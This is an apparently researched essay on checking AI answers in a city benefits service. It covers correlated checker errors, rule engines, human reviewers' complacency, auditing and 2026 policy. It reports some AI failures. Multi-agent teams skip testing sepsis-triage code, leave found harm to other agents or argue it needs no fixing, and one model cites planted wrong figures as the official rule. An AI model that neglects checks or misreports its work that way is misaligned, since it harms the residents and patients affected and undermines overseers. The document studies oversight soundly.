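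Even a checker that has the right record may disregard it. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked models to grade answers against them. The models often relied on what they had learned in training instead, and common changes to their instructions didn't solve the problem. The reference was wrong in those tests, but the same habit could lead a checker to reject a correct answer when the record is right and its training is out of date, such as when a city has just cut a deadline from 90 days to 30.

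Reference answers can also mislead a checker when many answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues found that giving judges of news summaries the original article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that identify a real error. Adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single answer. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) notes that judges with only reference answers give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging the scores of several judges doesn't help, because they all rely on the same incomplete references.

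### A written specification

A source supplies facts, while a specification states what a good output has to do. Zietsman (2026) argues that when one AI model writes software and another reviews it, a reviewer without a specification can only check the code against itself. It has to infer the program's purpose from code that may be wrong. It can spot a contradiction or a familiar bug, but a well-written program that does the wrong thing will look correct. A reviewer from another developer may know things the first model doesn't, but it still lacks a specification.

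As a remedy, Zietsman proposes a set of examples that a computer can run. One for the benefits service might state that a resident with a housing allowance who starts a job has 30 days to report it. The computer runs the program on that case and checks whether the result is 30 days.

To test the argument, Zietsman planted bugs in short programs and had AI models review them without a specification. Claude found all five textbook bugs, such as a leap-year error, every time. The models did worse with bugs that broke a specialist convention. One program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Gemini caught the swap every time, but Claude and OpenAI's Codex missed it in all five attempts, and Claude cited the swapped figures as the official rule. Another program broke a medical coding rule, and four models each missed the error in all five attempts.

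The specifications caught every bug, but this means little because they targeted the exact mistakes that Zietsman had planted. The results also count against the strictest form of the argument, because a reviewer's training is a kind of outside standard, and it was good enough for textbook bugs. The argument is strongest for rules that are local, recent or unpublished, which include many of a city's benefits rules.

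A review made without a standard can do harm if the first-line system acts on it. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its work in response to a judge that couldn't see the instructions the work had to follow. The share of requirements the work met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised the share from 84% to 87%. Most real checkers see more than this judge did, but a judge that saw the user's request without the detailed requirements lowered the share nearly as much.

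Song's experiment with planted errors is a partial counterexample. The two weaker reviewers from other developers scored two to three points higher when they didn't see the original request, and the strongest did about equally well either way. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance. A request for a tutorial is also a poor specification if it doesn't state which facts the tutorial must get right.

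A specification can lower both the miss rate and the correlation, but only for the cases it covers. If the policy team mistakenly writes 90 days into the specification, an assistant and a checker that both follow it will make the same mistake every time. Zietsman acknowledges that no automatic check against a specification can find such an error, and recommends testing with users and watching how people use the system.

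### Rules, databases and calculators

Ordinary software can check, without a language model, whether a quotation appears in a document, whether a date falls within a period or whether a sum is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using such fixed checks wherever they exist and keeping AI judges for criteria that no program can test. A fixed check gives the same result each time, and a persuasive explanation can't change it. It also shares no training data with the assistant, which removes one likely cause of both making the same errors.

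Tests on citations show both the strengths and the limits of such checks. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested several methods for telling real citations from fabricated or garbled ones. The table applies each method's error rates to 1,000 citations of which 20 are bad, a share they consider realistic for a scientific conference.

| Checker | Bad citations caught, out of 20 | Real citations flagged, out of 980 |
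|---|---|---|
| DOI look-up | 4 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, unaided | 18 | 158 |
| GPT-5.1, unaided | 17 | 403 |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 19 | 468 |
| Rule-based tool, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20 | 36 |

Looking up a citation's DOI, the identifier a publisher gives a paper, causes few false alarms but misses most bad citations, partly because many citations have no DOI and a fabricated one can have the DOI of a real paper. Database searches helped GPT-5.1 catch more bad citations, but the model tended to call a paper fake as soon as one database didn't list it. The best arrangement used fixed rules as the first tier and sent only the unsettled cases to a model. Its figures are an upper limit because Kim and colleagues developed the rule-based tool alongside the test. Even at that limit, nearly two-thirds of the citations it flagged would be real, so someone would have to check each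 one before accusing an author.

A database and a model can also share errors. Models often flag papers that appeared after their training ended, and databases can be slow to list new papers, so both may flag a genuine recent one. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reviewed five citation tools and found that incomplete records and mistakes in extracting references also limited them. Even an accurate citation can point to a paper that doesn't support the claim.

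An entailment model can sometimes replace a language model for checking whether a source supports an answer. It is a small model that only classifies whether one statement follows from another. Kumar and colleagues used one to match each claim in an answer to evidence in the source. It found 92.7% of the errors, about the same as a language model with the same source, and raised a quarter fewer false alarms. On summaries that reworded their source, however, its balanced accuracy was only 52.2%, barely better than guessing.

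The case for replacing AI verifiers is stronger for eligibility rules, which often have exceptions to exceptions. For example, a resident may have to report a new job unless it is temporary, but still have to report a temporary job that pays more than a certain amount. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested language models on rules of this kind against an engine that applies written rules mechanically. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right answer in 61 of 68 cases under an invented law on spacecraft certification. When they repeated the seven failed cases ten times each, it was wrong all 70 times, so asking the model again would not have helped.

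By April, the model got about 67 of the 68 cases right, although its name had not changed. Simpson and colleagues see the change itself as a problem, because a service that tested the model in March could not rely on those results in April. A rule engine moves the uncertainty from each answer to the written rules, which people can inspect and correct. Their company makes the engine, which got all 225 of their scenarios right because the answer key came from formal versions of the same rules. The engine also beat three leading models on 949 cases from an outside legal benchmark, which is better evidence.

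Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, explains that an answer key is a weak test of a legal program when both come from the same reading of the law, because they can share a misreading. An assistant and its checker can share an error in the same way. Bae wrote a program that decides whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium-sized enterprise, and compared its verdicts with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports. They agreed 83% to 86% of the time, and 89% to 90% after Bae added a provision that let some companies keep their old status until March 2018. That provision is in an appendix to an amendment, not in the main text of the law.

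Companies may misstate their status, so some of the remaining disagreements may not come from errors in the program. But the city's systems could miss a provision in the same way. If the new 30-day deadline doesn't yet apply to residents who already had an allowance, an assistant and a rule program that both rely on the main text will give the same wrong deadline for them.

The objection to replacing AI verifiers altogether is that most questions from the public can't be reduced to rules. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for turning suitable laws into code, but concedes that much of the law may never be convertible. Words such as "reasonable" and "good faith" are deliberately vague, to leave room for circumstances and changing norms. People also read clearer provisions differently. In an experiment described in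 *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025), three experienced coders separately turned parts of Australia's Copyright Act into rules. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. Two programs written separately from the same law would at least disagree where it is unclear, which would be a good reason to escalate.

Even when a rule is clear, a person or system has to decide whether it applies. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, gives the example of a database that finds 343 matching accounts but returns only the first 100. If an AI agent reports that there are 100, a fixed check can prove it wrong. But no check inside the database can establish whether a user who says "during March" means when something happened or when someone recorded it.

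A resident might tell the benefits assistant, "I've started helping out at my cousin's café." Before a rule program can check the assistant's reply, a language model would probably have to decide whether this is a job and when it began. That model can misread the message the same way the assistant did, and the program will then apply the right rule to the wrong facts. A check on dates and amounts also wouldn't stop an answer that deals with only part of the question, as GOV.UK Chat's inaccurate answers often did.

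The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on fixed checks alone, but it is no reason to have an AI judge check a deadline when a table of deadlines would do. The city also has to decide whether to give a reliable calculator to the checker or to the assistant. Suppose the calculator is wrong on 1% of questions and the unaided assistant on 10%. If the assistant takes its answers from the calculator, about 1% of answers are wrong. If the calculator only checks the assistant, and their errors are independent, at most 0.1% of answers are wrong and get through, but the calculator stops about 11% of all answers. A city that can't handle that many stopped answers would do better to give the calculator to the assistant and have the checker use a different record.

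### A better checker or a more different one

Suppose the assistant errs on 10% of questions and the city has to choose between two checkers. Checker A has a miss rate of 5%, and its misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the assistant's errors. Checker B has a miss rate of 15% but a correlation of only 0.1. A miss rate here is the share of all questions on which the checker would approve a wrong answer if it received one. The formula for two checkers that miss the same case also works for an assistant and a checker:

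Checker A: 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.300 × 0.218 = 3.1%

Checker B: 0.10 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 0.300 × 0.357 = 2.6%

Out of 1,000 answers, 100 are wrong, and 31 of those get past checker A but only 26 get past checker B. B is safer even though it misses three times as often, because its misses mostly fall on questions that the assistant gets right. But if B's correlation is 0.2 instead of 0.1, 36 wrong answers get past it and A is safer. The two checkers let through the same number when B's correlation is about 0.15. In the comparisons of model families, average correlations between models from different developers were 0.26 or more, so a second language model may not be different enough to make up for such a high miss rate. A checker that uses separate evidence is more likely to make up for it.

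The city could also try to improve whichever checker it has. The table shows the errors that would remain if the city halved either the checker's miss rate or its correlation with the assistant.

| Checker | Shared errors now | After halving the miss rate | After halving the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.1% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| B | 2.6% | 1.5% | 2.0% |

Checker A is already accurate, so it benefits slightly more from a different source of evidence. Checker B benefits more from becoming accurate.

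False alarms could reverse the choice. If A blocks 3% of the 900 correct answers (27) and B blocks 8% (72), choosing B would stop five more wrong answers but block 45 more correct ones. Using both, with either able to block an answer, would leave only about 8 wrong answers if, among the assistant's wrong answers, A's misses are unrelated to B's, but it would block about 97 correct ones.

The city can make this choice by counting how many of its assistant's actual wrong answers each checker approves, without estimating the correlation. Because 31% and 26% are close, it would need about 1,300 wrong answers to have a good chance of detecting the difference, which means reviewing some 13,000 answers by hand. If it can review only a few hundred, it will still detect a checker that shares most of the assistant's errors, but it probably won't be able to separate A from B, and could reasonably choose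 between them on false alarms and cost.

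## Who checks the checkers and who is responsible

A checker reduces harm only if its verdict changes what reaches the public, which is the third premise of the argument for the design. Suppose the benefits assistant gives 50 wrong answers in a day and its checker flags 40 of them. A caseworker clears 8 of the 40 by mistake, and another 6 go out because nobody reviews them before the review period expires. Residents then receive 24 wrong answers, although the checker missed only 10. A test of the checker alone would show that it catches 80% of wrong answers, but the service stops only 52% from reaching residents.

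Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include this requirement in their definition of human oversight. An overseer has to monitor the system and intervene, which requires enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to act on it. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for harm they have no power to prevent. A caseworker who receives a list each morning of the previous day's flagged answers is in that position.

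### Does checking ever end?

If the assistant needs a checker because it makes mistakes, the checker seems to need one too. Shark, in *AI auditing AI*, calls this the infinite regress problem. It can be put as an argument:

1. Every AI needs a checker.
2. Every checker is an AI.
3. Therefore every checker needs another checker, and no check is final.

The second premise is false, because a caseworker or a program with a table of deadlines can also be a checker. But caseworkers make mistakes and tables go out of date, so a critic can revise the objection to say that anything fallible needs a checker and every checker is fallible.

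The Etzionis reply that a checker has a different purpose from the system it checks. This helps when the danger comes from that system's purpose. For example, an assistant that its developers tuned to finish conversations quickly may cut corners that a checker has no reason to cut. A different purpose doesn't help when an outdated page misleads both systems.

The Etzionis' reply about reputation has a weakness besides the time a reputation takes to form. They wrote in Issues that less reliable checkers are less used "by those who do seek oversight", and companies that want to find their mistakes will indeed prefer a strict checker. But a company that only wants to show that it has a checker may prefer a lenient one, and a reputation for leniency would then help a checker win its business.

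The best of the replies about machines compares the checker to a household circuit breaker. A breaker responds to one quantity, the current, and an electrician can test it directly, so nobody needs a second breaker to watch the first. Some checks on AI are also simple enough to test thoroughly, such as a rule that the assistant can never change a resident's bank account without the resident's confirmation. Checking whether an explanation of appeal rights leaves out something important is different, because no single quantity measures that.

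The Etzionis also proposed keeping people as the final authority, but those people may not notice when they should step in. A third layer of AI would itself need checking, and the Etzionis conceded that they knew of no way to build a perfect system.

That concession does little to weaken the case for the design, which claimed only that less harm would reach the public with checkers than without them. The regress argument is right that being certain of a checker's verdicts would require an endless series of further checkers, but a checker can be worth having without that certainty. Suppose the first checker reduces the assistant's wrong answers from 50 a day to 10, a second reduces them to 6, and a third to 5. Each tier reduces the harm even though none is perfect, and the city can stop adding tiers when the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

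*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on how institutions can keep up with AI output, describes the regress of checkers in terms of accountability. If a person is accountable for a decision and approves it because an AI verified it, someone has to check that AI. If another AI does so, it needs checking too, and the chain ends with a human reviewer, who has limited time.

The chain can be shorter than this suggests, because testing a checker is much less work than repeating all its verdicts. The city could collect 300 answers that caseworkers have identified as wrong and run the checker on them. If it misses 60, its true miss rate on answers like these is probably between 16% and 25%, which is precise enough to decide whether to keep it. The city would have to repeat the test when the assistant or the rules change. Testing the checker doesn't mean a person has reviewed any particular answer,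 so it can't satisfy a law or professional standard that requires individual review.

### People as the top tier

A caseworker at the top tier can phone a resident or find out that a page is outdated, but may also be tired, rushed or too ready to trust the AI. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI gradually weakens the skills that oversight requires. People who approve requests all day stop reading them closely, and those who see a machine's recommendation before forming a view tend to agree with it. Over longer periods, reviewers who no longer do the underlying work lose the knowledge they need to recognise a mistake. Developers may then train the system on these approvals, which rewards output that is easy to approve without close reading.

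Mitchell and colleagues draw mostly on earlier research and don't test their conclusions experimentally. Their argument is also stronger for agents than for chatbots. They answer the objection that people will adapt to AI as they did to search engines by pointing out that following an agent through many fast steps is harder than judging a document. A caseworker who reads one answer about a deadline is doing something closer to judging a document. But the high approval rates for Claude Code's permission requests suggest that the worry about agents is well founded.

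*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) measured how much attention people lose when a reliable machine has checked the work first. In the experiment, 42 students looked for defects in 320 images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, and others received images that a robot had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects, and all 5 misses came in the last quarter of the images. People working after the robot found an average of 3.3 of those 5 defects, compared with 4.2 for people working alone.

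Both groups uncovered almost all of each board and said they had made a serious effort. Mitchell and colleagues suggest monitoring whether reviewers' times fall while their approval rates stay the same, but this might have revealed nothing here, because the participants seem to have kept looking while paying less attention. The human check was still useful. If participants left the robot's correct marks alone, the two together found about 94 of the 96 defects, three more than the robot found alone.

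Hiding the first verdict may prevent some of the loss. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets in a task modelled on breast screening. Neither inspector showed any sign of slacking when the second couldn't see the first one's marks. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors, but they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, teams of two found more targets than people working alone.

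To hide the checker's verdict from caseworkers in the benefits service, the city would have to remove the label from the screen and also mix in some answers that the checker passed. If caseworkers receive only flagged answers, they know the verdict on every one. Reviewing passed answers takes time, but it also lets the city estimate the checker's misses, which it can't do from flagged answers alone.

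Reviewers also tend to overlook rare errors. Airports deal with this by inserting fake images of weapons into baggage scans, and Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors in an AI's output in the same way. A caseworker who misses several could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, regularly do some cases without AI, and have no stake in approval. They acknowledge that measuring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could misuse the results. A city that planted wrong answers would also need to be very sure that none could reach a resident.

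### When reviewers run out of time

Even attentive reviewers have limited time. Naito writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review, L is the time each one takes, and C is the time reviewers have. When V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or all of them get less attention. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners search less and grant more patents when a promotion leaves them fewer hours per application, and that the patents they grant are then less likely to be valid.

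More accurate AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In Naito's example, AI helps applicants submit three times as many applications to an agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. If the agency once approved 40 harmful applications out of 1,000, it now approves 60 out of 3,000.

How bad that is depends on whether one counts total failures or the failure rate. Each application is half as likely as before to lead to a harmful approval, and the agency has also handled many more good applications. Naito argues that the total number of failures is what matters in fields where errors cause severe or irreversible harm. That seems right for unsafe drugs, but for questions about housing allowances, the share of wrong answers may be a fairer measure, because a resident who gets a correct answer benefits from the larger service.

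Hiring more reviewers only delays the problem if the load keeps growing by a percentage each year. In the escalation example, the second tier blocked about 19 answers a day for a caseworker to review. At ten minutes each, one caseworker could review 42 in a seven-hour day. If the load grew by 30% a year, it would pass that limit in about three years, and a second caseworker would add only another 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more, so Naito proposes caps on how much material enters review, based on features a computer can count, such as the length of a patent application.

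Naito's model is theoretical, and its growth rates are assumptions. It also applies less well to a city, which has a limited number of residents, than to a patent office that receives applications from anyone. Caps would also be hard to justify in a benefits service because, as Naito acknowledges, waiting and other obstacles tend to burden people with the fewest resources, who are the people a benefits office serves. The city could instead stop using the assistant for the subjects that produce the most escalations and give residents a staffed phone line for those.

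### Why AI agents in teams check less

Some developers divide work among several AI agents, which creates more places where a warning can be ignored. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine built on the same model. The study used five of Anthropic's Claude models and ran most arrangements about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less. They couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating just the 27 needed to reach 95% would bring the average cost to $1,445. In the other programming task, the agents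 wrote a program to recommend 50 news articles and had to choose between attracting views and avoiding misinformation.

In the basic team, a project manager split the work into eight parts and gave one to each of eight programmers, who couldn't message each other. In one task, the safety score was the share of sepsis cases treated, and in the other it was the share of recommended articles that weren't misinformation.

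On sepsis, the basic team scored 59 percentage points lower than a single agent when both used Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On news recommendations, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the model alone, or even from tests of the team on another task.

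Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it missed patients. When they did, they were less likely to try to fix the problem. Some said another agent should deal with it, some argued that it didn't need fixing, and some did nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an emergency. They add that keeping to an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm.

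On the sepsis task, 84% of the average gap between teams and single agents disappeared once the analysis accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it. This is strong evidence that a lack of checking caused the gap, but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. On the news recommendation task, the same behaviours explained only 16% of the gap, and even that could be chance. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a convincing explanation for the sepsis gap, but at best a partial one for the news gap.

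Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each programmer a reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review everything. A programmer couldn't finish a part until the reviewer approved it. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. On sepsis, telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help, and neither did requiring them to report concerns to the manager.

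In the most reliable remedy, the manager both wrote a document setting out what safety required of the whole system and made one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. The table shows how much each arrangement raised the safety score compared with the basic team, in percentage points across the five models.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
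| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Team with both document and lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The group chat's gain on sepsis and the safety lead's gain on news recommendations could be due to chance. On sepsis, the safety lead helped mainly by getting the team to test and repair the program. The document hardly affected testing and seems to have made the agents more cautious in their own parts of the work.

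These safety scores don't include the cost of caution. A program that treated every patient would score 100% for safety, at a cost of $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues measured cost separately and used the single agent's balance between safety and cost as their standard. Their results therefore show how to make a team behave more like a single agent, but they don't establish that the single agent's balance is right.

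A third set of tests involved consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients such as a predatory lender. With Opus 4.1, teams again did worse than a single agent. Teams with an independent ethics lead did better than the single agent, and adding a safety document helped further. The gaps were smaller for most other models. All the agents in the study were Claude models, so teams that use non-Claude models, or a mixture, may behave differently.

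The failed reviews are the most relevant result for a public service. A city might have one agent find the rule, another write the answer, a third check its tone and a fourth fill in the form. Each could approve its own part while none checks whether the finished answer is right for the resident. Judging by what worked and what failed in the experiment, the city would do better to give one checker that job, and the power to hold the answer, than to add a reviewer for each part.

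### Sagan's warning about redundancy

Long before these experiments, the political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether more protection is always safer. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) warned that this could make the facilities less safe, because extra guards increase the chance that one of them is working for the attackers, and each guard may take less care when others are there. The economists Benoît and Dubra (2007) similarly argue that people who know a safety system has backups can be acting rationally when they take too little care.

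*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows that the value of adding guards depends heavily on how much they affect one another, which Bunn accepts that they do. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn instead uses a proportional loss of 15% or 5% for each additional guard. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they otherwise act independently.

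| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under Sagan's assumption but almost certain to succeed under the mildest one. Bunn added that larger forces have other advantages, such as enough people to always post two guards where one traitor could cause a catastrophe. There was no public data on which curve was closest to the truth, so Bunn recommended measuring it in mock attacks.

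The inspection experiments provide a little of that data for people who check one another's work, and they point to the milder curves. People checked less carefully when they could see a colleague's or a robot's results, but two checks still found more than one check did. AI teams did worse, with nine agents often performing less well than one. The cause is probably different, because a language model doesn't get tired or save its energy when others are on duty. The agents' assigned roles seem to have narrowed what they checked. A city can't make every caseworker feel solely responsible, but it can avoid telling an AI checker about the other tiers and test whether that makes the checker stricter.

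### Who owns the checkers

One company often supplies both the assistant and the checker, and writes the rules that define a bad answer. This makes sense because the company knows its system best, can read its activations, and can fix the errors the checker finds. But it also bears the cost of finding them. If the city's supplier earns a fee for every question the assistant settles, it has a reason to count a half-answered question as settled, and to treat an omission that discourages an appeal as a matter of style.

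*Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* leaves much of this choice to owners and users. The Etzionis argue that those who build and use a technology should have the final say over its oversight because they are responsible for it, and they expect makers and users of driverless cars to want a checker that prevents speeding. But many drivers like to speed, and the people a speeding car endangers may be neither its makers nor its users. The Etzionis also expect courts and law enforcement authorities to have their own oversight systems, but these would help mainly after an accident.

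Definitions matter even when nobody is acting in bad faith. The consulting tests in *Aligning AI Teams* used an Anthropic model to judge proposals by other Anthropic models, using ethical standards from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. That is a reasonable way to test whether the models meet their developer's stated aims, but it can't show whether the public would choose those aims.

Shark argues for independent auditors by comparing AI with finance, where investors don't rely on a company's own word for its accounts. An outside auditor has no product to defend and can compare several companies by the same standard. But the auditor may use the same AI model as the company, and could then make the same errors.

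The main practical obstacle to auditing a checker is access to data. An auditor who receives only the conversations a company selects can't measure how often the checker misses errors. The auditor also needs to know which answers the checker flagged and what happened to them. Companies have some legitimate reasons for secrecy, since publishing a checker's rules would help people get around them, but confidential inspection would address much of that concern.

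Privacy is a harder problem for a benefits service, where conversations may reveal debts or illness. An auditor could avoid reading them by posing as a resident and asking prepared questions, as reporters in effect did with New York's chatbot. This doesn't require the company's permission, and it tests the answers that reach the public. But it can't show which tier failed, or whether the assistant talks real residents out of appeals they would win.

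Outside audits also cost money. Reviewing 300 answers at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which a large city can pay for but a small town may not be able to. Towns that use the same product could share the work, although each would still have to test the answers about its own local rules.

Political control is the most serious objection to giving the job to a public body. Whoever defines manipulation can influence what an assistant tells people about the government. A city that wanted fewer appeals could define manipulation to include accurate encouragement to appeal, and its own auditor might go along with that. The outside checker for a public service therefore has to be independent of both the city and the supplier. An ombudsman with a published definition of manipulation and a duty to report its findings would be a better choice than an office under the mayor.

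### What the audit duties of 2026 require

Independent audits became part of American AI policy in 2026, at first mostly as promises. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the accord, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. It also reports that the White House was considering whether to make them binding.

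The accord originally had no deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external auditors, form internal safety teams and publish a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, they will set minimum internal standards for those controls, and each company aims to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

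The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies choose their own auditors, so the conflict of interest that outside auditing should reduce remains. The government's role also raises the question of political control, because the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also reports that President Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety.

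An Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models) to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. In *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

Neither the accord nor the Illinois audit requirement checks individual answers. Gaube and colleagues distinguish oversight that can stop a single output from oversight that improves the system over time or enforces rules on the organisation. The audits enforce rules on the organisation. An auditor might test whether a developer's safety classifiers work, which would indirectly protect everyone who uses the model. But the duties fall on the developers of the most powerful models. A city that adds its own documents and checker to one of those models is responsible for those additions, which the developer's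 auditors may never examine.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. According to Naito, these people must be able to monitor the system and to detect and deal with anomalies. Mitchell and colleagues note that they are also expected under the Act to guard against their own tendency to trust the system. This duty to have capable overseers is different from a duty to have somebody approve every answer.

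For a single wrong answer, the most direct legal duty may still be the ordinary one in the Air Canada case, where the tribunal held the airline responsible for what its chatbot told a customer. Under that reasoning, the city would be responsible for a wrong deadline whether its assistant, its checker or a hurried caseworker let it through, which gives it a reason to make the whole arrangement work. That incentive is weaker because a resident who never learns that the assistant was wrong will not make a claim.
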